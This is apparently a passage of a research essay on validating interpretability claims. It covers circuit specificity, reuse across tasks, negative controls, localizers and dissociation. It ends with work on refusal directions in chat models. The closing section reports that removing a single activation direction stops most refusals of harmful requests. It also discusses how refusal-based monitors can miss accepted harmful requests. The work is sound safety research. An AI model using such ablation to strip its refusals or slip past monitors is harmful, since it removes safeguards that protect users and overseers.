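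Random controls also need more than one draw. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated five heads at a time in three models and compared the damage with that from ablating five random heads in the same layers. For IOI in OLMo 1B, ablating the heads that attended most to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 32 points. Ablating the first random set raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the selected heads look infinitely more important than random ones. But across ten random sets, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. On another task, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, ablating five selected heads concentrated in the first layer lowered accuracy by 81 points. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so the 81-point drop alone is not strong evidence that the selected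 heads matter specifically for this task.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the components that two tasks' circuits don't share are specific to their own task. For each pair of tasks, they separately ablated the shared components and those unique to each task, this time using only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. On five of the six tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the unique ones hurt other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

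Addition was the exception. Ablating the components unique to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. In the two Llama models, the circuit for an addition prompt contains essentially all 28 MLP blocks, while circuits for the other tasks average 17 to 22. The components unique to addition must therefore include several MLP blocks, which fits Stolfo and colleagues' earlier finding that MLP blocks compute the results of arithmetic problems.

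Some of the other tasks may be too similar for a fair test of specificity. CopyColors and the two ARC tasks are all multiple-choice, and their corrupted prompts change only the order of the options. The search therefore targets components that help the model choose the right label. The three tasks' RelP circuits overlap with a Jaccard index of 0.46 to 0.86. A circuit for choosing labels should matter to all three tasks, so a small gap between them could mean that the circuit has a specific function but the wrong name.

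Ablating whole components also tests only whether the components are specific to a task, not whether the connections between them are. Two tasks could use the same MLP block but connect it to different heads, and ablating the block would damage both. Rai and colleagues found circuits of edges for addition and entity binding that didn't work on each other's tasks, so the two tasks could share blocks and still connect them differently.

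### Neurons and sparse features

Ablating a task's neuron circuit damages that task much more than others, but it damages the others too. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the addition neurons removed all accuracy on addition, and CopyColors and the two ARC tasks each lost 55–72% of their accuracy when their own circuits were ablated. These four tasks still lost 26–31% of their accuracy when other tasks' circuits were ablated.

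Circuit size could explain part of this difference. The CopyColors circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 6,900 neurons, while the other five average about 1,200, so ablating it removes far more of the model. But size can't explain the result for ARC Challenge. Its circuit has only about 170 neurons, compared with an average of nearly 2,600 for the other tasks, yet ablating it hurt performance on ARC Challenge more than ablating the other circuits did.

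Because reuse is low, the shared neurons are only a small part of what the model uses on any one prompt. At the median, a task's circuit contains about 4% of the neurons in a single prompt's circuit. An experiment on the shared neurons can therefore identify something that matters to the task and still leave most of the mechanism for each answer unexplained.

Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features, which people can often interpret, in Gemma 2 2B. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for whole components. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Most of that improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%.

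A circuit can be consistent across prompts and still leave out the features that determine the answer. On the IOI task, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred across prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated the top 10% of features for each prompt separately, the correct name became more than 100,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the prompt template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

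This would be a clear case of a circuit that captures the template instead of the task, but the evidence is incomplete. The top 10% for a single prompt contains at least 1,000 features, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more features. A feature that responded only to the template would also have the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts and would score zero, so the shared features must respond at least slightly to the names or their positions.

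### When the method matters more than the task

EAP-IG and RelP often identify different components as important. Their circuits for the same task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks have an average index of 0.56. If the circuits are the same size, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for one task share about 37% of their components, compared with about 72% for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

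Li and Subramani report this contrast but don't interpret it in terms of construct validity. One can go further than they do and read the overlaps as a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with the tasks as constructs and the two scoring methods as measures:

| Circuits compared | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | Near 0 for most pairs |
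| Different tasks, both RelP | About 0.38 | Near 0 for most pairs |

By Campbell and Fiske's standard, two methods applied to the same task should find more similar circuits than one method applied to different tasks. The component circuits fail this test because, on average, the choice of method affects which components are in the circuit more than the choice of task does. A circuit from one method is therefore weak evidence for a name such as "the addition circuit". The neuron circuits pass, but the overlap between methods is still low, at 0.16. If the two circuits are the same size, nearly three quarters of the neurons in one are missing from the other.

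The failure is clearest in the Gemma models, where EAP-IG selects nearly all the MLP blocks for every task. In the Llama models, the number of shared components implies that the circuits EAP-IG finds for different tasks overlap by roughly 0.35 to 0.4 on average. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by 0.15 to 0.45, so task and method may affect the Llama circuits about equally. The matrix also omits the overlap between circuits found for different tasks by different methods, which would show how much of the 0.23 is due to the task.

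The two methods also measure slightly different things. RelP estimates the effect of putting clean activations into a corrupted run, and EAP-IG estimates the reverse, so they can disagree without either being wrong. A paper should therefore report whether the circuit's name still fits when a different method is used to find the circuit.

### Reuse as a discovery

Overlap between tasks, which has looked like a defect so far, might instead show that a model uses the same procedure for different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) makes this case with IOI and a task called Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then end with a question about the pencil's colour. Its grammar and subject matter are unlike IOI's, but in both tasks the model has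 to choose one of several earlier words and copy it.

In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits contained 32 attention heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. In both tasks, the same heads detected repeated words and the same mover heads copied the answer. The main difference was in how the model chose the word to copy. In IOI, the inhibition heads steered the mover heads, but in Colored Objects they spread their attention over all the colours and didn't help the model choose. Other heads signalled to the mover heads which object the question was about instead.

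Merullo and colleagues used this difference to predict how to correct the model's mistakes. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, as these heads would in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because their attention to the wrong colours fell and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit. The inhibition heads therefore seem to affect the mover heads in the same way in both tasks.

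Li and Subramani object that shared components don't show a shared algorithm if unrelated tasks also use them. Merullo and colleagues partly anticipated this, finding that only 17–25% of the components in their circuits for Greater-Than and for naming capital cities were also in the IOI or Colored Objects circuits. They expected the capitals task to reuse mover heads, since the model has to extract the city from its representation of the country. Four of that task's seven mover heads were shared. The 78% figure counts only attention heads, so it doesn't reflect the MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's circuits.

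Larger models may not reuse the same heads across tasks. In GPT-2 XL, none of the ten most important heads for IOI were among the ten most important for Colored Objects. Some heads still acted as mover heads on both tasks, so a model may use the same procedure on both without relying on the same heads.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied circuit reuse in a small model trained to edit strings of symbols. Its operations include copying, repeating and reversing a string, and swapping its first and last symbols. The repeat and swap circuits could also copy, with accuracies of 90% and 65% respectively, but the copy circuit could not repeat or swap well. This suggests that copying is a step in both.

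Their results also show why overlap is a poor measure of shared function. The circuits for reversing and swapping had one of the highest overlap indices, 0.42, but the reversing circuit swapped symbols correctly only 1% of the time. Faithfulness scores can be just as misleading when two operations produce similar outputs. The copy circuit scored 0.64 for faithfulness on swapping, because most symbols stay where they are in both operations. It scored 0.01 on the symbols where the correct answers differ.

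### Distinguishing a shared algorithm from common infrastructure

Ablating a component of a shared algorithm should damage tasks that need the algorithm much more than tasks that don't. The comparison should therefore include at least one task that supposedly uses the algorithm and one that doesn't. If the ablation damages both equally, the component may be something that almost everything in the model depends on.

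A more demanding test is to change what the component does and predict the new answer. The head in Llama-3.2-3B that attends to digits in addition and names in IOI may fetch the items that a task is about. If so, inserting its output from "47 + 63 =" into "12 + 25 =" should push the answer towards the sum of 47 and 63, and inserting its output from another IOI prompt should favour a name from that prompt. If the insertions only made the model worse at both tasks, they would show only that the head is causally relevant. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend stating which operation a component performs and predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

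Checking whether a component contributes the same thing on every prompt isn't enough to show whether it is specific to the task. Replacing Li and Subramani's component circuits with averages did almost as much damage as setting them to zero, so the shared components must carry information that varies between prompts. But they could still do general processing that many tasks use, because turning different words into usable representations also produces different outputs.

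### Negative controls

A negative control is a test in which the proposed mechanism should have little or no effect. Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out criteria for claims about circuits, recommends reporting at least one. Its *Criterion C3 — Task Specificity* requires a circuit to score at least about twice as high on its own task as on an unrelated control task. A component that scores 0.48 on subject–verb agreement and 0.10 on Greater-Than passes, with a ratio of 4.8. If it scored 0.45 on Greater-Than, the ratio would be 1.07, and "general information processing" would describe it better than "agreement".

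Elsewhere, Mechanistic Validity recommends a related control task instead, such as subject–verb agreement for IOI, because modular arithmetic would be too easy to tell apart from IOI. It's best to use both kinds of control, since an unrelated task can reveal that the model uses the circuit for many kinds of task, and a related one can reveal that the circuit's name is too narrow or wrong.

A ratio from one circuit can also be misleading if one task is easier to disrupt than the other. Suppose ablating the IOI circuit lowers performance by 60 points on IOI and 10 on agreement. This might be because IOI is more fragile. But if ablating the agreement circuit lowers performance by 10 points on IOI and 60 on agreement, IOI's fragility can't explain both results. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, and Mechanistic Validity describes it as the strongest evidence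 of specificity.

*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines several negative controls with other checks in one protocol. It has four parts, which a researcher could apply to IOI as follows:

| Check | Example for IOI |
|---|---|
| The effect survives irrelevant rewording | Change the setting and sentence structure but keep the same recipient |
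| The effect disappears on matched negatives | Use a similar prompt that needs no recipient, such as one ending in "John wanted to" |
| The intervention does little damage elsewhere | Measure subject–verb agreement after ablating the circuit |
| The circuit beats a cheap alternative of the same size | Ablate the same number of heads, chosen by a simple rule such as how much they attend to names |

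The protocol also varies the strength of the intervention and plots its effect on the target task against the damage to other tasks, because a single strength can make a circuit look more or less specific than it is. In an invented example, halving the circuit's activations lowers the IOI score by 40 points and the agreement score by 5, while setting them to zero lowers the scores by 60 and 45. Someone who tested only the zero setting would conclude that the circuit is barely specific. A simple alternative might lower the IOI score by 40 points and the agreement score by 20. It would do less damage to agreement than zeroing the circuit, but it would be clearly worse than halving the circuit's activations, which has the same effect on IOI and does less damage to agreement.

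So far, the evidence for the protocol comes from a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2 small. In these tests, results on the target task alone did not reveal failures involving particular words and negation.

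## Using several tasks to isolate one capability

Control tasks can show that a circuit matters to more than its own task, but not which of the task's demands it meets. Psychologists deal with impure tests by using several for the same ability, as Miyake and colleagues did with three dissimilar tasks for each executive function. Researchers studying a model can similarly choose several tasks that share the target capability and little else, find a circuit for each, and look for parts that these circuits share and that the circuits for control tasks lack.

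Suppose the capability is comparing the size of two numbers. These invented tasks would suit it:

| Format | Target task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a number | "The war lasted from 1842 to 18" | "The war began in 1842. Again, it began in 18" |
| Choosing a name | "Ann is 34 and Tom is 52. The older one is" | "Ann is 34 and Tom is 52. The one aged 52 is" |
| Yes or no | "Is 71 more than 48?" | "Is 71 the same number as 48?" |

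Each control has the same format as its target task and also requires the model to read numbers, but not to determine which is larger. After finding all six circuits, the researcher selects the components that occur in most of the target circuits and few of the control circuits. Requiring them to occur in every target circuit would be too strict, because Makou and colleagues found that the edges common to all searches can leave out much of what a model needs. Finally, the researcher ablates the selected components and tests the model on a fourth comparison task and its control, neither of which was used in the search. If the components compare numbers, the model should fail the new task and still pass the control.

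This design can't isolate a capability that every task requires. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates the demands of 19,535 benchmark items. All of them require language, but 97% require it only at the two lowest levels, and the paper questions whether its statistical model can estimate language ability from such data. Every text prompt uses language, so "language" in a study of a "language circuit" has to refer to something narrower, such as grammar.

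### Formal and functional language tasks

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meanings. Functional competence means using language to achieve things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and keeping track of a situation. In people, formal competence relies on a set of brain regions called the language network, while functional competence relies largely on other regions. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, tested whether models have a similar division, using five tasks of each kind:

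| Group | Task | Example and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" (are) |
| | Gendered pronouns | "Maria said that" (she) |
| | Negative polarity | "The customer that the managers liked has" (never, because "ever" would be ungrammatical) |
| | Hypernymy | "Roses are a type of" (flower) |
| | Wug test | "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" (trults) |
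| Functional | IOI | Who receives the object? |
| | Entity tracking | Which object is in Box F? |
| | Colored Objects | What colour is the textbook? |
| | Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" (43 or later) |
| | Capitals | "France, whose capital," (Paris) |

They ran the capitals task in both directions, giving 11 circuits for each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen-2, Mistral and OLMo). For each task, they ranked edges with EAP-IG on 500 examples and kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Average circuit size ranged from 0.4% of the model's edges for pronouns to 4.75% for hypernymy.

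They compared circuits by overlap (a Jaccard index) and by cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of the performance on one task another task's circuit recovers:

| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

If formal competence were a single unit, the formal circuits should share many edges with each other and few with the functional circuits, but the difference in overlap is small. An algorithm that grouped tasks by overlap put Greater-Than with three of the formal tasks, and hypernymy with IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking.

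An overlap of 0.15 is not as small as it looks, because even circuits for very similar tasks may only reach 0.3 to 0.4. The two directions of the capitals task reached 0.43. The realistic maximum is well below 1, as it is for correlations between unreliable psychological tests. But this limit also applies to mixed pairs, so it doesn't explain why formal pairs overlap only slightly more than mixed pairs do.

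Cross-task faithfulness gives more support to the distinction. When the algorithm grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, it put all five formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones. The separation was even clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

Neither group has a single set of parts that all its tasks depend on. The formal circuits are somewhat better at each other's tasks than at functional ones, but a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance can't replace the original. Hanna and colleagues suggest that models have a pool of formal mechanisms and can solve some tasks with more than one combination of them. Part of the similarity among formal circuits might also come just from a shared way of representing number, since subject–verb agreement and the wug test both depend on the difference between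 singular and plural.

The overlap between the groups doesn't seem to come from using English for the functional tasks. In Llama-3 8B, Hanna and colleagues replaced those prompts with nearly wordless versions, such as "1842 < 18", and the overlap remained low but above zero. Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks. Excluding the edges that all circuits shared shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

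These results depend on each task being in the right group. Hanna and colleagues count IOI as functional partly because people seldom give things to themselves, and a model could use that knowledge to find the answer. But a model that picks the name that isn't repeated, as GPT-2 small mostly seems to, doesn't need that knowledge. Linguists also disagree about whether hypernymy belongs to formal competence or to world knowledge. Using several impure tasks is better than using one, but researchers still have to decide what each task measures.

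### Localizers from brain imaging

Brain researchers usually find the language network with a localizer, a short experiment that compares brain activity in two conditions. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) ran one of these experiments on language models. They recorded the output of every layer for 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, then picked the 1% of units (single numbers in those outputs) whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences.

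Setting the language units to zero lowered performance on three language benchmarks far more than zeroing random units did, in all ten models tested. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" with random units zeroed, but mostly repeated the word "fool" with the language units zeroed.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that the localizer identifies a language network. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model. If the localizer picked out these units, zeroing them would break nearly everything the model does. The worry is reasonable, but AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a *t*-value, which divides the difference between conditions by its variability, so large activations alone shouldn't get a unit selected. The selected units could still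 include more of these outliers than the random ones did. A control using random units matched for activation size would show whether the outliers explain the effect of zeroing the selected units.

The method worked less well for other capabilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard and easy arithmetic problems. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialized units for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four.

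*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated these two comparisons in 11 language models and five models that also process images. Ablating the selected units did not do significantly more damage than ablating random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units the arithmetic localizer selected lowered accuracy more than ablating those the theory-of-mind localizer selected.

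A localizer selects units by their activity, but a unit can respond to a difference between conditions without affecting the answer. The conditions may also be poorly chosen. Hard and easy problems both require arithmetic, so subtracting the activity on easy problems from the activity on hard ones mostly leaves whatever makes a problem hard.

Localizers have been more successful with grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used one for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, and found that different types of agreement rely on some of the same units. But ablation had a specific effect only when the set of units was small. Ablating the top 0.5% of units had an average effect of 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. With the top 5%, the effect was 15.2%, compared with 12.7% for random units.

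### Single and double dissociation

A single dissociation, in which ablating a circuit damages its own task more than another task, may occur only because the first task is more fragile. A double dissociation, in which ablating each task's own circuit damages that task more than ablating the other task's circuit does, rules out this explanation. It also rules out the explanation that one ablation is more destructive overall, because that ablation would then damage both tasks more.

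A double dissociation supports the claim that two tasks depend on at least partly different components. The tasks may still share other components, and the result doesn't show what the different ones do. If one task requires a number and the other a word, the two circuits might differ only in how they produce the answer. Testing each capability with several tasks in different formats makes this less likely.

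*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tests for a single dissociation in 20 models. It predicts that ablating theory-of-mind units will impair theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning, but not basic language tasks. The paper concludes that the two social abilities share some units that matter causally. However, its control was to ablate the least active units, and the results of Jamaa and colleagues suggest that removing such units isn't always harmless.

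Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for dissociations on a much larger scale, with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, according to which brain network probably handles each in people. They didn't use a localizer. Instead, they estimated each MLP neuron's effect on the answer with attribution patching and kept the top 0.1% for each task. Then they replaced those neurons' activations with values from corrupted prompts while the model did each of the other tasks. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

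| Group | Own neurons ablated, other tasks in the group | Own neurons ablated, tasks in other groups | Other groups' neurons ablated, tasks in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is good evidence of double dissociation between language and the other groups. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, because neither of its differences was statistically significant. The main comparison, a drop of 25.9 points within groups and 2.5 between them, mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 within-group comparisons. Giving the four groups equal weight would reduce the within-group drop to about 19 points.

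Prompt format might explain some of the similarity within groups. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Three social tasks use a similar template, so one could test this explanation by checking whether their neurons overlap more with those for the physical tasks or with those for the other social tasks.

Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording and meaning could explain the groups. Grouping tasks by shared neurons matched the four intended groups with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while grouping them by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39. GPT-2 small, which fails the reasoning tasks, showed a clear separation only for language. The groups therefore don't come from vocabulary alone. But GPT-2 small tended to prefer the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so its results are weak evidence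 about whether a shared template affects models that can do the tasks.

Han and colleagues found much clearer divisions than Hanna and colleagues did, possibly in part because the two studies counted different shares of the model. When Han and colleagues counted the top 0.1% of neurons, the average overlap was 12.9% within groups and 3.0% between them. When they counted the top 5%, it was 14.1% within groups and 10.2% between them, close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues report for formal and mixed pairs. The comparison is loose because one study counted neurons in large models and the other counted edges in small ones. Still, the neurons with the strongest effects may be specific to one kind of task, while a circuit complete enough to perform the task also needs many parts that other kinds of task use.

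The studies also disagree about what happens without "language" units. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that ablating theirs leaves a model unable to do any task presented in words, but ablating Han and colleagues' language neurons hardly affected reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences against made-up words, which picks up almost everything involved in reading a sentence, while Han and colleagues compared phrases like "the key" and "the keys", which picks up only what depends on grammatical number. Replacement values probably aren't the main reason for the disagreement, because zeroing the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B also lowered accuracy on the other groups' tasks by only 0.7 points.

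### When a task hides the capability

These methods look for parts that help a model succeed, so they can miss a capability if the model fails the task for some other reason. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank made the general point that auxiliary demands can make a model look less capable than it is. These demands are a form of task impurity. They are whatever a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as following instructions or answering in a certain format.

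*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model asked to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" may fail because it receives tokens instead of letters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer a false-belief question in the required format but still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

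Han and colleagues had this problem with seven of their physical tasks. Accuracy was too low when they asked the questions directly, so they added two solved examples to each prompt. They excluded any task on which a model got fewer than 60% of the prompt pairs right, so without the examples they might have found no neurons for deciding whether an object such as a rubber duck floats. The examples probably helped by making it clear what kind of answer to give, rather than by teaching the models about floating.

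Failing to find a circuit is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should make the task easier without giving away the answer, for example by adding solved examples or comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two given answers, and then search again. If the model stays at chance under several such changes, a missing capability becomes a more plausible explanation.

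Auxiliary demands can also make a circuit look more important than it is. Jamaa and colleagues scored the answers that models wrote out, while AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the given options. With written answers, ablation can lower the score by disrupting the answer's format, even if the model can still work out what a character believes.

### What carries over from people to models

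Miyake and colleagues could estimate latent variables because their 137 students differed. If all the students had been equally good at inhibition, inhibition would not have contributed to any correlation, although every student would still have used it. Most circuit studies examine one model at a time, so they have no differences between models to analyse.

The statistics of latent variables therefore don't carry over to circuits. The overlap between two circuits isn't a correlation, so researchers can't use it to calculate a loading or a share of variance. Psychologists' formula for unreliability doesn't apply either, although repeating the search for a circuit shows how much overlap to expect between two circuits for the same task.

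The logic of comparing tasks carries over to language models, with transfer and ablation in place of correlations. If circuits for dissimilar tasks share components, and removing those components damages a new task of the same kind but not its control, that is evidence for the proposed capability. The difficulty of naming what the tasks share also carries over, because the shared components may serve some other demand common to all the target tasks.

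Unlike psychologists studying people, researchers studying a model can run the same prompt any number of times without the model learning from it, record every activation, and change one while leaving the others alone. They can therefore directly test the causal claim that Borsboom and colleagues considered essential to validity. The results can still be hard to interpret. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that when a network spreads a representation over many units, damaging a few of them reveals only part of what they do.

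Studying many models restores the variation that latent variables depend on. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to analyze the results. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with answer formats. Among the other 48, they tested whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly.

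For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks for different concepts often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks for the same concept did. For safety concepts such as bias, benchmarks with the same label often agreed poorly. Desai and colleagues caution that this doesn't make them bad benchmarks, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. The way a benchmark was scored (Campbell and Fiske's "method") predicted similarity better than its concept (their "trait") did, with standardized coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

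This kind of analysis can help researchers choose tasks for a circuit study. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A researcher who used BBQ accuracy as one of several measures of bias might therefore find a circuit for reasoning about missing information.

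But correlations across models can't show whether two abilities share a mechanism. Larger and better-trained models tend to improve at many things at once, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor. Their finding that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models similarly is therefore compatible with a model using different neurons for each. Han and colleagues' results illustrate how a model can use different mechanisms for two tasks even if models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other.

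The two approaches would be more informative together. A researcher could find the proposed number-comparison components in several dozen models and measure how much each model relies on them. If the components do compare numbers, models that rely on them more should do better than their general ability predicts on new comparison tasks, but not on the control tasks.

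## Applying the tests to claims about refusal

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers want to know what inside a model produces a refusal. But models also decline when a question is ambiguous, when they don't know the answer, or when someone asks about their hidden instructions. "Refusal" may therefore name one capability, or several that produce similar wording. Researchers studying refusal have mostly looked for directions instead of circuits.

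### Directions in activation space

An activation is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space. Many researchers think models represent some concepts as directions, so that moving an activation along the arrow strengthens the concept.

The usual way to find a direction is to run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations for each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

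$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and their averages are (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then *r*, the difference between the averages, is (4, 3). To test whether this direction affects behaviour, a researcher can add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs (steering) or remove the part of each activation that lies along it. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

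A direction describes a signal in the residual stream. Unlike a circuit, it doesn't identify the components that write or read that signal, and there may be many. Both depend on which two sets of prompts are contrasted, so a direction can also pick up any average difference between them.

### The claim of a single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful requests from safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at every layer for each of the fixed tokens between the user's request and the reply. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts without changing much else. On new prompts, adding this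 direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped most refusals of harmful ones.

This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but at least four things differ between the two sets of prompts:

| What differs | Harmful set | Harmless set |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the request | Harmful | Harmless |
| What the model decides | To decline | To answer |
| How the reply begins | With a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" | With an answer |
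| Where the prompts come from | Safety test sets | A general instruction set |

The models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones, so averaging can't separate the first three. The way of scoring refusals doesn't help either. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase, which measures the wording and assumes that it reflects the decision. (They also had a second model check whether replies were harmful.)

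In one of their examples, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and explained that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may only have made the model begin a refusal, after which the model gave the kind of reason that usually follows.

Picking the best of many candidate directions can show that a single direction is enough to control refusal, but not that it is the only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested has regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions.

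### Harmfulness and refusal

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires cases where the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They used the two groups where the model behaved as intended, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, as reference points, then checked which of these the other two groups resembled.

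At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests were similar whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, activations for refused requests were similar whether or not the requests were harmful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have misjudged the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. If so, the activations just before the reply could still represent the model's mistaken judgment of harmfulness.

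They therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't distinguish the two directions. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1. This is weak evidence that they represent different concepts, because directions from different token positions could differ for other reasons.

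The better evidence comes from a task in which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse favour opposite answers. In the prompt, a user wants to make a cake, and the model must answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to switch the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

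In a forum discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, because a real refusal would decline to answer the question at all. The reply was that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words of refusal. This is an unusually clear case of one name covering two constructs. Most of these experiments would not distinguish a model that declines to help from one that is just more likely to produce "No" or "Sorry".

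The objection also weakens the conclusion about the refusal direction. If that direction directly promotes the word "No", the effect could be strong enough to hide a change in the model's judgement of harm. Repeating the task with neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would remove this problem. The result for the harmfulness direction is more secure, because "Certainly" is the opposite of what a push towards refusing would produce.

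Two later papers identify components that fit this division. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses two contrasts. Comparing prompts that differ by one word identifies attention heads that respond to the harmful word, and comparing pairs of responses identifies other heads, along with neurons, that write a refusal signal during the reply. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Attention already carries a stronger signal of harmfulness than the MLP blocks before that training, especially in early layers, while MLP blocks contribute most of the refusal signal in the trained models. Changing the attention outputs shifts the refusal signal, but much less when the later MLP outputs are held at their original values. This would be expected if recognition comes first and affects refusal through the MLP blocks.

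The distinction matters for monitoring. If a model accepts a harmful request, a monitor based on its refusal signal is likely to miss the request, but one based on its harmfulness signal may catch it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector based on the harmfulness signal that performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to recognise unsafe text.

### Several reasons to refuse

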